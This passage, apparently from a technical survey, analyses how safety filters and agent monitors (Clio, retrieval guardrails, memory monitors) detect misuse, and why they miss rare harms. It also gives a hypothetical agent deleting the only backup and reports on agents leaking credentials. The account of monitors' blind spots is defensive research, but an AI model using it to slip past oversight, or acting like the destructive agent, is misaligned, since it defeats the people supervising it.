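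These waits also assume that a cluster can keep growing for as long as needed. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* doesn't say how long SESG keeps conversations for clustering. If SESG started over every week, a harm that occurs once a day would average seven cases per week and almost never reach 30. If it started over every 30 days, the cluster would reach 30 cases about half the time, assuming that cases occur independently. If only half the cases joined the cluster, that chance would fall below one in a thousand.

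Lowering the minimum would give staff more conversations to read. If live traffic resembled the training data, 1% of conversations would exceed the cut-off, which is 10,000 a day out of a million. The real figure could be higher. AdaptiveGuard sets its cut-off the same way, and its published precision implies that about 3.5% of ordinary test prompts exceeded it. Staff can't read even 10,000 conversations a day, and most would be harmless. A minimum of 30 also suits the next stage, which uses at least that many cases to describe the new harm.

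Still, the rule gives priority to whatever is common among the unfamiliar conversations. A new film or game could produce a cluster of 30 within minutes, while a dangerous request that occurs once a month would never produce one. TikTok's selection of seeds from dense clusters and Meta's removal of single-prompt clusters have the same weakness. Sangfor's staff can still learn of a rare harm from a customer, but only after the filter has let it through and the customer has noticed.

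### How Clio groups conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system with a broader purpose than SESG. It lets Anthropic's staff see what people use Claude for, whether harmless or not, without having to read the conversations. Claude first summarises each conversation in at most two sentences, leaving out names and other private details. An embedding model then turns each summary into 768 numbers.

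Next, an algorithm called k-means divides the summaries into *k* clusters. It starts with *k* centres, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its cluster, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters barely change. Claude gives each cluster a name and short description, then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that staff can browse.

SESG clusters only unfamiliar conversations, but Clio normally clusters everything in its sample. Clio's k-means step assigns every conversation to a cluster, however odd, so five conversations about an obscure poison would probably join a larger cluster on a related subject.

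The cluster's name is then unlikely to mention the poison. Claude bases the name on a random sample of 50 summaries from the cluster, along with 50 similar ones from outside it for contrast. In a cluster of 1,000 conversations, the chance that the sample includes any of the five is only 23%. Even if it did, Claude is instructed to choose a name that reflects most of the summaries.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is "not useful" for identifying rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. They also keep the exact number of clusters secret, because abusers could use it to work out how much coordinated activity they could carry out without it showing up as a separate cluster.

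Clio's accuracy tests do not cover rare subjects. One test used 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 broad topics, and Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic. On a similar set of harmful conversations with 18 topics, it got 84% right. The topics averaged about 1,000 conversations each, so these results don't show what happens to a topic with only five.

### What the privacy minimum hides

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, it discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few user accounts. Anthropic says this keeps Clio from exposing subjects that so few people discuss that they could be specific to individuals. The account minimum would also remove a cluster of thousands of conversations if they all came from one account.

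Anthropic has not published the minimum. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on Clio's privacy protections, gives 50 conversations as an example. Tamkin and colleagues used a sample of a million conversations for their general survey. To reach a minimum of 50 in a sample that size, a subject would need to account for at least 0.005% of traffic. A harm that occurs once per million conversations would be far below that.

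This minimum does not apply to safety investigations. For those, Anthropic keeps small clusters, skips the final privacy check of cluster descriptions and can link the results to accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff can see these results. The privacy rule therefore hides rare harms only from researchers and the public. Anthropic's safety team has difficulty finding them because of the clustering and the sample size.

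Later work with Clio has kept the minimum for research. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) applied it when studying how people use Claude at work. Anthropic also applies it in Anthropic Insights, which lets outside partners ask questions about a sample of conversations. Partners could use Anthropic Insights to study common kinds of misuse, but a harm could be missing from their results even if someone had asked for it.

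### The safety failures that Clio found

Clio's successes mostly involve large groups. It revealed a network of accounts that asked Claude for keywords on the same topic in order to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so judging them one by one would have given no reason to block them. Clio also exposed accounts that used the same complex prompt for sexual role play, and others that were reselling access to Claude.

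Clio also revealed weaknesses in Anthropic's existing safety classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues took a random sample of 500,000 conversations, had Claude rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5, and compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Clusters with high ratings but few flags suggested that the classifiers were missing harms, while clusters with low ratings but many flags suggested false alarms.

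The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an extremely sexual and violent novel, and 31% in a cluster about unrestricted role play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, questions about computer security and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters.

This comes close to measuring recall by kind of harm on live traffic, but some conversations in the role-play cluster may have been acceptable, so 31% is not the classifiers' recall. The standard was also Claude's own ratings. Although these agreed well with human ratings on a check of 200 conversations, they would miss a harm that Claude doesn't recognise. Tamkin and colleagues had the data to compare the classifiers' performance with cluster size, which would have been a rough test for popularity bias,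 but they do not report this.

The sample was also too small to reliably include very rare harms. A harm that occurs once per million conversations has a 39% chance of appearing among 500,000, and would usually appear just once if it did.

Narrowing the sample before clustering can help, but only if staff know roughly which conversations are likely to contain the harm. Before the 2024 US elections, Claude selected conversations related to American politics, and Clio clustered only those. Suppose a harm occurs in 20 out of a million conversations, and all 20 are among the 10,000 about politics. Its share rises from 0.002% to 0.2%, which gives it a better chance of forming a visible cluster. Anthropic also used this approach after giving Claude the ability to operate a computer.

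### Counting and reviewing without clusters

Researchers who already know which harms they are looking for don't need to cluster conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) measured defined patterns of harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The most common severe pattern, a potential to distort the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of them, or about 1,140 conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily.

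Anthropic also reviews users one at a time to find harms that nobody has defined. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for Claude's computer-use feature. A language model summarises each interaction. It then usually combines all of one user's summaries into a report, rates the potential harm and cites the interactions that support its rating. Staff read the reports that look most concerning.

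This system needs no minimum number of similar users. The model has instructions to flag a list of known harms and anything else that is clearly harmful. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which were not on the list. Staff judged 96% of a sample of Claude's summaries accurate enough to assess harm and 98% complete enough, but Sumers and colleagues don't report what share of unlisted harms the system finds.

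But explosives are a well-known danger, and the model had probably learned about them from its training text. So we can infer little from this case about harms too new to appear in that text.

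## Monitors that judge agent actions by past cases

AI agents run commands, edit files and send emails as well as answering questions. Several research groups have built monitors that judge such actions by looking up similar past cases. This is harder than looking up similar requests, for three reasons.

The harm may lie in a sequence of steps. An agent might open a customer list, compress it and upload the file, and only the combination amounts to theft. If the monitor embeds one step at a time, it can't detect the combination. If it embeds the whole record, a decisive step may have little effect on the vector.

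The same action can also be safe or harmful depending on context. *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) includes a test built from questions to a hospital database, where the right verdict depends on whether the user is a physician, a nurse or an administrator. Administrators, for example, should not see diagnoses, so two identically worded requests can need opposite verdicts.

Labelled cases are also scarce. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025) collected 2,293 labelled records of agent behaviour for *AgentAuditor*, whereas Xiaohongshu's library of posts has 40,000 cases. Their safety records cover 17 settings and 9 types of risk, and their security records cover 12 settings and 6 types. This averages about ten records for each of the 225 possible combinations of setting and risk type.

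### A guardrail for research agents

Deep research agents plan a series of web searches, read the results and write a report. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail that checks the user's request, the plan, the web sources and the report. At each stage, it looks for past cases from that stage whose similarity to the current one exceeds a threshold. It gives the closest ones to a language-model judge, along with their categories and the confidence of the earlier verdicts.

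The past cases also help determine which verdicts a person must confirm. The judge rates its confidence in each verdict from 0 to 1, and the guardrail asks a person to confirm the verdict if the rating is below a cut-off.

| Level | What triggers it | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | None of the triggers below | 0.5 |
| Cautious | A similar past case with medium or high severity or low confidence, or medium or high severity at the previous stage | 0.7 |
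| Conservative | Severity that rises from stage to stage, repeated high-severity events, recent human intervention or very high-risk keywords | 0.8 |

If no stored case is similar enough, the judge decides from scratch, and the guardrail stays at the standard level unless something else triggers more caution. A request that resembles a known harm therefore gets more scrutiny than one that resembles nothing on record. Xiaohongshu's filter instead sends unmatched posts to a human reviewer.

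The confidence cut-off does little to make up for this. In tests with five language models, the guardrail missed 33% to 45% of the risky requests but asked for human help with at most 1% of all requests, so its confidence was above the cut-off for nearly all the misses. Huang and colleagues sometimes say a reviewer confirms the verdict and sometimes say the user does. A user would be a poor judge of their own harmful request.

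The memory can also turn a mistake into a precedent. The guardrail stores its own verdicts, and the judge has instructions to "remain consistent with prior decisions". If the guardrail wrongly passes a rare harm, it will retrieve a case marked safe for the next similar request. People have more chances to notice and correct such a mistake when the harm is common.

On average across the five models, the system blocked or revised about 40% of risky items without the guardrail and 57% with it. Huang and colleagues measured how much each stage contributed but not how much the memory did, so the past cases may account for little of the gain.

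### Prohibited and allowed behaviour in one record

*SHE* (Safety Harness Evolution; Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) improves an agent's harness, the software that controls what its language model sees and which tools it can use. The harness has a system prompt, a set of rules, a tool policy and a safety memory. Each record in the memory pairs a prohibited behaviour with an allowed one, lists blocked and allowed cases, and includes keys for retrieving the record.

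Qu and colleagues illustrate this kind of boundary with a request to download the best note-taking app on a user's phone. The agent may recommend apps and point to the official store, but it must leave the installation to the user. SHE learned this boundary as rules rather than as a memory record, but the form is the same. Pairing the allowed action with the forbidden one shows which detail separates harmless from harmful, which two separate cases in a library may not make clear.

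SHE learns by running an agent on 15 tasks, both normally and under five kinds of attack. A language model diagnoses the failures and proposes changes to the harness, and SHE keeps a change only if safety improves and usefulness does not fall. SHE adds a boundary to the memory if the failure persists after two rounds or returns after a fix. Because SHE repeats the same 15 tasks, a failure that is rare in practice can still qualify if it is hard to fix. But an operator who wanted to learn from a one-off incident in live traffic would first have to turn it into a repeatable task.

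Qu and colleagues don't specify what happens when no key matches. The rest of the harness still applies, so the action is probably allowed unless a general rule blocks it. For instance, in the phone example, before SHE had learned a rule about apps, the agent searched for apps, opened one and tried to install something. A general rule about high-impact tools stopped only the installation.

The memory seems to help. On 185 tasks that SHE had not trained on, attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time with the full harness and 7.7% when Qu and colleagues put back the original memory, which had a single entry. The same swap raised the rate of unsafe behaviour without an attack from 19.8% to 26.4%. Replacing any other part of the harness with its original version did less damage on either measure. GPT-5.5 both proposed the changes and judged these results, which weakens the evidence.

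SHE also reduced harm on AgentHarm, a separate set of 440 harmful tasks for agents. The average harm score, as judged by GPT-4o, was 51.9% without protection, 19.8% with the original harness and 9.8% after learning. Qu and colleagues present this as evidence that SHE works on unseen risks. However, they did not check which kinds of harm were absent from the 15 training tasks. Nor did they test the memory separately on AgentHarm, so general rules could explain the whole improvement.

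### How AgentAuditor and GuardAgent choose their examples

AgentAuditor judges complete records of what an agent did. For each record, a language model describes the setting, the type of risk and the agent's behaviour. The system embeds these descriptions and the record itself, then groups similar records into clusters, with about one cluster for every ten records. Only the record closest to the centre of each cluster goes into the library. The language model then writes an explanation of each chosen record's label.

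This leaves about one stored example for each combination of setting and risk. A risk that appears in only one record is likely to be left without a stored example, because the clustering method, FINCH, links every record to its nearest neighbour, so no record can form a cluster alone. AgentAuditor therefore merges isolated examples with other records, whereas Meta's filter discarded them.

To judge a new record, AgentAuditor finds the eight most similar stored records, narrows them to three by comparing the descriptions, and gives those three to the judge with their explanations. It doesn't require a minimum similarity, so a record with an unfamiliar risk still gets three precedents, even if they are irrelevant.

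An experiment by Luo and colleagues gives some idea of how irrelevant precedents affect a monitor's judgments. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to judge agent records from the R-Judge dataset.

| Examples given to the judge | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6% | 81.2% |
| Three at random | 92.7% | 82.8% |
| Three most similar | 96.3% | 96.1% |

Random examples raised recall but hardly improved accuracy, so they must have caused many more false alarms. The judge needed relevant examples to tell harmful from harmless behaviour reliably. This result is only a rough guide to performance on unfamiliar risks, because even the random examples came from the same dataset as the test. The main tests have the same limitation, since Luo and colleagues excluded the stored records from them but the remaining records can closely resemble the stored ones.

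GuardAgent relies less on precedents for its verdicts. An operator writes the safety rules, and a language model turns them into a plan and then into code that checks the agent's action. The model uses past cases as examples of how to write such checks. GuardAgent retrieves these cases by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, so it uses no embeddings at this step.

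GuardAgent always retrieves a fixed number of cases, but if none is relevant, the model can still work from the rules. Its accuracy was above 98% on the hospital test and above 83% on a web agent test that used six rules, such as a ban on renting a car without a driving licence. This design should detect a rare violation of a written rule more easily than a harm that no rule covers.

### Deleting the only backup

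In an invented example, a company asks an agent to free up disk space. At step 12, the agent learns that last night's copy to another site failed. At step 30, it deletes a folder of local backups, which are now the only ones. The monitor's library has 5,000 past file deletions, all judged harmless, including deletions of caches, old logs and backups that had newer copies.

The ten nearest cases have similarities between 0.88 and 0.94, so a vote among them allows the deletion. Sending unfamiliar actions to a human would not catch this one, because it closely resembles past cases. The command may be identical to a harmless one in the library. If the monitor embeds all 30 steps and weights them equally, the failed copy makes up about 3% of the average.

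A language-model judge might still stop the agent, since it has probably learned that backups matter. But it would be given only harmless precedents, and its input would have to include step 12. The guardrail by Huang and colleagues would find no severe past case for this agent and would stay at the standard level. A general rule against destructive commands, like one in SHE's original harness, could stop the deletion without any precedent.

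Suppose the operator adds one harmful case, in which another agent deleted the only copy of a payroll database. Its similarity to the new deletion is 0.86, but enough harmless cases are more similar to keep it out of the ten nearest, so the action still passes the vote. A rule that stops any action whose similarity to a harmful case is above 0.8 would catch it. But if 400 of the 5,000 harmless deletions are also above 0.8 in similarity to the payroll case, the same rule would interrupt about 8% of ordinary deletions. The operator might well remove the case to avoid the interruptions.

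Suppose instead that the payroll case is on the list. The guardrail then asks for confirmation if the judge's confidence is below 70%. If the judge is 75% confident that the deletion is safe, the deletion still goes ahead. Finding the right precedent helps only if it changes the judge's verdict or lowers its confidence below 70%.

A record in SHE's format could allow deleting a backup after confirming that another copy exists, and prohibit deleting the only copy. With "backup deletion" as a key, the monitor could find this record regardless of how many cache deletions it had stored. The record would also specify what the judge should check. Someone would still have to write it, and one incident might not be enough to determine the right boundary, since a record that prohibited all backup deletions would also fit the payroll case.

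### Checking what the agent remembers

A monitor can also detect some harms without a library of harmful cases. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that save notes from past tasks and retrieve them later. For example, an assistant at a medical practice might retrieve one patient's diabetes records while answering another patient with diabetes, and include private details in the reply.

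The monitor checks the retrieved notes before the agent writes its reply. It extracts the people and attributes, such as illnesses, from the new request and from each note. It then measures how closely these match, whether the contexts conflict, how similar and how old the notes are, and how many sources the notes come from. It uses these measurements to predict whether the reply will cause a violation. If it predicts one, the system can remove the suspect notes, answer without memory, or send the case for verification.

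Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated emails to a medical practice and a university registrar, with about 4,000 interactions each. They averaged the results over eight types of agent memory and kept the people and email threads in the test separate from those in training. Recall was 97.0% for the medical practice and 98.4% for the registrar. F1 was only 69.2 and 57.3, which implies that roughly half of the flags in the medical test and 60% of those in the registrar test were false alarms.

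The labels were also unreliable. Human reviewers who checked a sample agreed with only 62% of the automatically labelled violations in the medical data and 29% in the registrar data, though they found none that the labelling process had missed. If the samples are representative, the monitor's recall on real violations would still be at least about 94%, even if every labelled violation it missed was real. But its precision would be lower than the published F1 suggests.

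In principle, this approach is less exposed to popularity bias than a library of harms. A leak about a rare illness has the same structure as a leak about diabetes, because both involve retrieving one person's details for another. However, the monitor covers only harms that come from the agent's own notes, so it would miss the backup deletion unless a note had led to it.

A long harmless history can also affect the agent itself. In another experiment, Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave coding agents 20 tasks in which following a saved note would expose passwords or other credentials. They added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless notes. Violations increased in all seven combinations of model and software they tested. With GPT-5.4, violations reached two of the 20 tasks on one platform and six on another. A language-model judge that reads long harmless histories might become less careful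 in the same way, though the experiment did not test judges.

### Recall by frequency remains unmeasured

None of these five studies appears to break down recall by how common a risk is in the library or in traffic. Huang and colleagues come closest, with results for eight subjects. Their test had 180 prompts about civics and 59 about technology, yet the guardrail did better on technology with all five models. This is weak evidence against popularity bias, because the counts are of test prompts, not stored cases, and each subject includes many kinds of harm.

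The other studies provide even less evidence. Luo and colleagues deliberately balanced their collection, which reduces the differences in frequency that a test would need. Qu and colleagues break down their results by type of attack, while Al-Tawaha and colleagues average theirs over types of memory. Case-based monitors for agents may plausibly miss rare risks more often than common ones of equal difficulty, but this remains untested.

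## Testing a filter for popularity bias and correcting it

An operator could use a few thousand labelled requests to run the missing test on an existing filter. The operator would measure recall for each kind of harm, control for difficulty, and then change the filter's stored examples to see whether recall changes too.

### Sorting and counting

The first step is to sort harmful requests into kinds. Each kind should be narrow enough that its requests resemble one another, so "drugs" is too broad and "making one particular drug" is about right. The tester should settle the kinds before seeing the filter's verdicts. Otherwise the tester could easily group the misses together and create a gap that isn't there.

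Each kind of harm then needs two counts, one in traffic and one in the library or training data. The traffic count should come from a random sample, because the items the filter flags include few examples of the kinds of harm it tends to miss.

Dividing the results into only "common" and "rare" groups would be too crude. Schirmer and colleagues criticise a recommender measure that sorts popularity into three bins, because it can't detect bias within a bin. Similarly, a group of "under 50 entries" would mix kinds that have 40 entries with kinds that have none. It would be better to have separate groups for kinds with no entries, one or two, three to ten, and so on.

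### One false positive rate for every kind

Next, the tester chooses a false positive rate, such as 1%, and sets the threshold at the score that 1% of harmless requests exceed. The tester then measures recall for every kind at that threshold. With 10,000 harmless requests, about 100 will exceed it, and the true rate is probably between 0.8% and 1.2%. With a target of 0.1%, only about ten will exceed it, and the true rate could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%.

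Most of the harmless requests should come from ordinary traffic. The tester also needs a separate set of harmless requests close to each kind of harm, such as toxicology coursework for poisoning. Without that set, the test might not reveal that a filter gets high recall on a rare poison by blocking every mention of poison.

### Twenty-nine cases without a miss

If a filter's recall for one kind of case is *r*, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent test cases of that kind is *r<sup>n</sup>*. For *r* = 0.9 and *n* = 29, this is 4.7%. Catching 29 out of 29 therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that recall is above 90%. If the filter misses one case, showing the same thing takes 46 cases in total. Showing 99% recall takes 299 cases without a miss. Catching two out of two shows only that recall is above 22%.

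A filter with a true recall of 95% would pass this test only 23% of the time, and testing 250 rare kinds would require 7,250 cases, 29 for each. The cases must also be different requests, since 29 rewordings of one request mostly test a single request. The test is worth the effort for a few very severe harms.

Detecting popularity bias takes fewer cases, because the tester can pool kinds of similar frequency. However, cases of the same kind tend to be caught or missed together. If ρ is the correlation between two cases of the same kind and each kind has *m* cases, then *n* cases are worth only

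$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, 200 cases spread over 20 kinds are worth 54, while 200 cases spread over 100 kinds are worth 154. It is better to test many rare kinds with two cases each than a few kinds thoroughly.

### Separating rarity from difficulty

Suppose the test gives these results.

| | Recall on easy cases | Recall on hard cases | Share of hard cases | Overall recall |
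|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common kinds | 95% | 60% | 20% | 88% |
| Rare kinds | 90% | 55% | 70% | 65.5% |

The overall gap is 22.5 points, but among equally difficult cases it is 5. Most of the overall gap arises because the rare kinds contain more hard cases.

Difficulty should be rated by people who read the requests, not by the embedding model. An obscure drug may lie close to harmless chemistry in the embedding space because the model's training data contains little about it. Matching kinds on that closeness would remove part of the bias the test is supposed to find. A language-model judge is a poor source of ratings for the same reason. The tester should also match kinds on severity, since developers may have worked harder on the severe ones.

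### Changing the library

Matching never accounts for every difference between kinds, so the best evidence comes from changing the library while keeping the test requests the same. Ashrafi and Roth did something similar when they kept a small group of rare items fixed and added common ones around it.

The tester can cut a common kind from 200 entries to 50, 10, 2 and none, repeating the random draw several times at each size because the result with two entries depends heavily on which two remain. A rare kind can be built up with newly written examples. To measure crowding, the tester can leave the rare kind unchanged and add entries on neighbouring subjects, first harmful ones and then harmless ones. After every change, the tester has to reset the threshold to give the same false positive rate, or a larger library will look better simply because it flags more.

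In a hypothetical result, recall on a common kind falls from 96% with 200 entries to 70% with two, while recall on a rare kind rises from 40% with two entries to 75% with 200. The original 56-point gap shrinks to 30 points if both kinds have two entries and to 21 if both have 200, so the number of entries accounts for 26 to 35 points. The rest must come from difficulty or from the embedding model, and adding entries won't remove it.

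These experiments are easy to run on a library, and a small classifier takes only minutes to retrain. The results are harder to interpret for a language-model judge. Deleting the entries on a famous explosive leaves information about it in the model, so thinning out common kinds will understate the problem. Adding entries on rare kinds is more informative for a judge.

### Estimating what gets through

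Estimating how many harmful requests get past the filter in practice requires a random sample of the traffic it let through, because written test cases can't show this. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) studied the same problem in searches of legal documents.

Suppose reviewers confirm that 900 flagged requests were harmful. They also read a random 1% of the million requests that the filter passed, and find two more. Two in a 1% sample suggests about 200 in total:

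$$\widehat{\text{recall}} = \frac{900}{900 + 2/0.01} = \frac{900}{1100} \approx 82\%$$

Such a small count leaves a lot of uncertainty. Webber recommends a Bayesian method that starts from a nearly neutral assumption about the number of harmful items, updates it with the sample and simulates many plausible values of recall. For this example, the method gives a 95% interval for recall of about 58% to 96%.

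If the reviewers had found no missed harms, estimated recall would have been 100%, even though the filter could plausibly have missed 300 harms, which would put recall at 75%. Webber notes that this gives people who evaluate their own system an incentive to take small samples. Small samples also bias the estimate upwards. In one of Webber's examples, with 100 documents sampled from each part, the estimate averaged 31% when true recall was 25%.

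An operator can find more violations for the same effort by sampling risky items more often. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this daily. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its views times a risk score from existing safety models. Pinterest then divides each item's contribution to the prevalence estimate by its chance of selection to correct for the uneven sampling. In three policy areas, the share of violations in the sample was 6 to 11 times as high as when Pinterest sampled by views alone.

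Sampling by risk score works less well for rare harms that existing models fail to detect, because these get low scores and seldom enter the sample. An item with a hundredth of the usual chance of being sampled counts a hundred times when it is sampled. The estimate is still right on average, but it varies a lot from sample to sample. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, much less reliable risk scores made the confidence interval 63% wider. An operator looking for rare harms should keep part of the sample purely random.

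Labelling errors can do more damage than sampling. Pinterest uses a language model to label the sample, and Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content violates a policy, a labeller with a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the apparent violations false. A standard correction is

$$\theta = \frac{\theta_L - f}{r - f}$$

where θ is the true share of violations, θ<sub>*L*</sub> the share the labeller reports, *f* its false positive rate and *r* its recall.

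Harms are even scarcer in traffic that a filter has already passed. In the example above, they made up 0.02% of the 10,000 sampled requests. A labeller with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag about ten harmless requests along with the two harmful ones. Twelve apparent harms would imply 1,200 misses and a recall of 43%. The formula corrects this if *f* is exactly 0.1%, but an estimate of 0.11% would halve the corrected number of misses. Having people check the twelve flagged requests is safer, although they won't see any harms that the labeller missed.

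### Kinds that nobody has seen

A sample can also be used to estimate the chance that the next harmful input belongs to a kind missing from the sample. The Good–Turing estimate of this chance, published by I. J. Good in 1953, is *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n*, where *n* is the number of harmful inputs in the sample and *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of kinds that appear exactly once. If 40 kinds appear once among 2,000 harmful inputs, the estimate is 40/2,000, or 2%.

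This is because 40 of the 2,000 inputs are each the only one of their kind. An input removed at random has a 40 in 2,000 chance of being one of these, which would have counted as new if the others had come first.

The estimate assumes that the inputs are independent draws from the same traffic as future ones. It is too low if the filter itself flagged all 2,000, since kinds of input the filter always misses can't appear among them. An attacker who deliberately tries something new also breaks the assumption.

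The estimate also depends on how finely the tester divides harms. It is 100% if every request counts as its own kind of harm and zero if all harm counts as one kind. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) treats its estimates as upper bounds because its grouping method leaves paraphrases in separate groups. It makes sense to calculate the estimate with both a coarse and a fine division.

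A guarantee quoted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows how little 2,000 cases can prove. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate differs from the true chance by at most

$$\frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}$$

For 2,000 cases and 95% confidence, this is 11.4 percentage points, so the true figure could be as high as 13.4%. The guarantee has to hold for any distribution of kinds, so it allows for much more error than is usual. The number of kinds seen once would typically vary by about six by chance, which changes the estimate by 0.3 points.

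Another problem is that a team may recalculate the estimate after every batch and stop testing once it looks good enough. This makes it likely to stop too early. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, derive an upper bound that stays valid however often the team checks it. They imagine a gambler who bets that new kinds of failure now appear in less than a share *u* of sessions. After each session, the gambler's capital is multiplied by

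$$1 + \lambda(u - z)$$

where *z* is 1 if the session shows a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet. As long as the true rate is at least *u*, the gambler can't expect to gain. Capital that has grown twentyfold is therefore good evidence, at 95% confidence, that the rate has fallen below *u*. For *u* = 2% and λ = 1, this takes 152 sessions in a row without a new kind. A single new kind would wipe out almost all the capital, so the actual method averages over many bet sizes and starting points.

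Li and colleagues tried this by drawing at random from 5,001 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. The chance that the next session would show a new kind of failure started at around 15% and was still not far below 10% after 3,000 sessions. They also adapted the method to unreliable automatic labels. To show that the chance was below 10%, one version needed 896 human-checked labels on average instead of 3,045, but it had to run through 8,943 sessions instead of 3,045.

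An operator may also want to know about kinds that have appeared only once or twice. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, propose measuring the total probability of all kinds with fewer than a set number of examples. If *f*<sub>2</sub> and *f*<sub>3</sub> are the numbers of kinds seen twice and three times, Good–Turing puts the probability of all kinds seen fewer than three times at

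$$\frac{f_1 + 2f_2 + 3f_3}{n}$$

With 40 kinds seen once, 25 seen twice and 20 seen three times, this is 150/2,000, or 7.5%. In their experiments on movement sensors and hospital records, Pal and colleagues instead used each kind's observed share, which would give 4.5% here because it assigns no probability to kinds that haven't appeared.

A filter with high overall recall may still miss whole kinds of documents. *FOMO* (2021) considers a legal search that has found 100,000 relevant documents and missed about 25,000, a recall of about 80%. It estimates a 2.63% chance that the missed documents contain a topic absent from the found ones. At 60% recall, the chance rises to only 4.3%. But these estimates assume that the missed documents cover the same topics as the found ones, in the same proportions, and a filter with popularity bias violates that assumption.

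### Seven corrections

If the test finds a bias, the right correction depends on its cause. Few of the possible corrections have much evidence from safety data.

| Correction | What it changes | Evidence on safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas in the library | How many examples each kind has | Some, for risk levels rather than kinds |
| Reweighted training | How much each example counts | None known by kind of harm |
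| Thresholds per kind | The score needed for a flag | One small test on a disguise |
| Separate indexes | Which entries compete | None known by kind of harm |
| Hub reduction | The similarity scores | None known |
| Keyword search | How the filter finds entries | None known |
| A slower judge for distant inputs | Who gives the verdict | In use, without results by kind |

### Quotas and weights

A quota guarantees each kind of request a minimum number of entries in the library. Suppose again that each entry has an independent 20% chance of matching a new request of its kind, so that two entries catch 36% of requests and 20 entries catch 99%. In a library of 10,000 entries, giving 20 to each of 250 rare kinds takes up half the space. That leaves 500 entries for each of ten common kinds, far more than they need.

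The experiment with Xiaohongshu's library supports this, though its labels were levels of risk within one subject. A quota also doesn't help with kinds that aren't on the list. Writing the examples takes the most work. If each rare kind has two examples, the operator needs 4,500 more examples, and they can't be near-duplicates of one another. Language models can write them, as they do for Sangfor.

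Reweighting makes each example of a rare kind count for more in training, for instance in inverse proportion to the number of examples of that kind, and it needs no new examples. In the earlier filter that compares a request with two averages, the rare harm at (0, 4) went undetected because the harmful average was next to the common harm at (4, 0). Giving the two kinds equal total weight would move that average to (2, 2), and the filter would flag the rare harm.

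The benefit of weighting kinds equally shrinks as the number of kinds grows. If *K* kinds each lie 4 units from the harmless average in mutually perpendicular directions, their equally weighted average is 4√(1 − 1/*K*) units from each of them. For 260 kinds this is 3.99 units, so each kind is almost as far from that average as from the harmless one. A separate average for each kind would work much better.

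Reweighting also magnifies mistakes. If there are 1,000 examples of one kind and ten of another, each of the ten counts 100 times as much, including any with a wrong label. For recommender systems, Zhu and colleagues warn that strong reweighting from the start of training may make the learned embeddings worse, so they introduce the weights gradually. They also show that errors in the weights directly affect the result. If reviewers see 10% of the cases of some harm but the operator assumes they see 5%, that harm counts twice as much as it should.

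Some filters already use a form of reweighting that doesn't help with rare kinds of harmful examples. Several of the classifiers that Ahmed and colleagues tested have a setting that balances the total weight of harmful and harmless examples, but it gives every harmful example the same weight.

### Thresholds and separate indexes

A lower threshold for a rare kind of attack can make up for its lower scores. Reflex-Guard, for example, caught the DrAttack prompts only at a much lower threshold than usual. It caught all of them at 0.03, 58% at 0.05 and none at 0.07. Because the catch rate drops so steeply, a threshold tuned on one batch of attacks could easily fail on the next. Two known examples of a kind are also far too few to set its threshold, so rare kinds would have to share one.

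The filter has to predict a request's kind before it can apply the threshold for that kind. Ahmed and colleagues suggest switching to the lower threshold when a request contains typical DrAttack phrases, such as "for educational purposes". A retrieval monitor can more simply use the kind of the closest harmful entry, and each entry can store its own threshold, as the cases in Xiaohongshu's library do. Both designs apply the default threshold to a new kind of harm.

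Ashrafi and Roth propose addressing crowding with separate indexes, so that each search covers only one category, but they did not test this. Films have recorded genres, but requests are unlabeled, so a filter would first have to classify each one. If it sent a request about a rare poison to the index for chemistry homework, it would be more likely to miss the request than if it had searched a single combined index.

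The filter could instead search every index and take the best few entries from each. This would stop common kinds from filling a judge's list, but with 260 indexes and three entries from each, the judge would have to read 780 examples. If a filter uses only the highest similarity to a harmful entry, separate indexes change nothing unless they have different thresholds, because the highest score across all of them is the same as the highest score in one combined index.

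### Hubs and keywords

Hub reduction lowers the scores of entries that are close to everything. Bogolin, Croitoru and colleagues (2021), in *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation*, do this with a bank of sample queries *b<sub>i</sub>*. If *s*(*q*, *j*) is the similarity between query *q* and stored item *j*, one version of the adjusted score is

$$\eta(q,j) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, s(q,j))}{\sum_i \exp(\beta\, s(b_i,j))}$$

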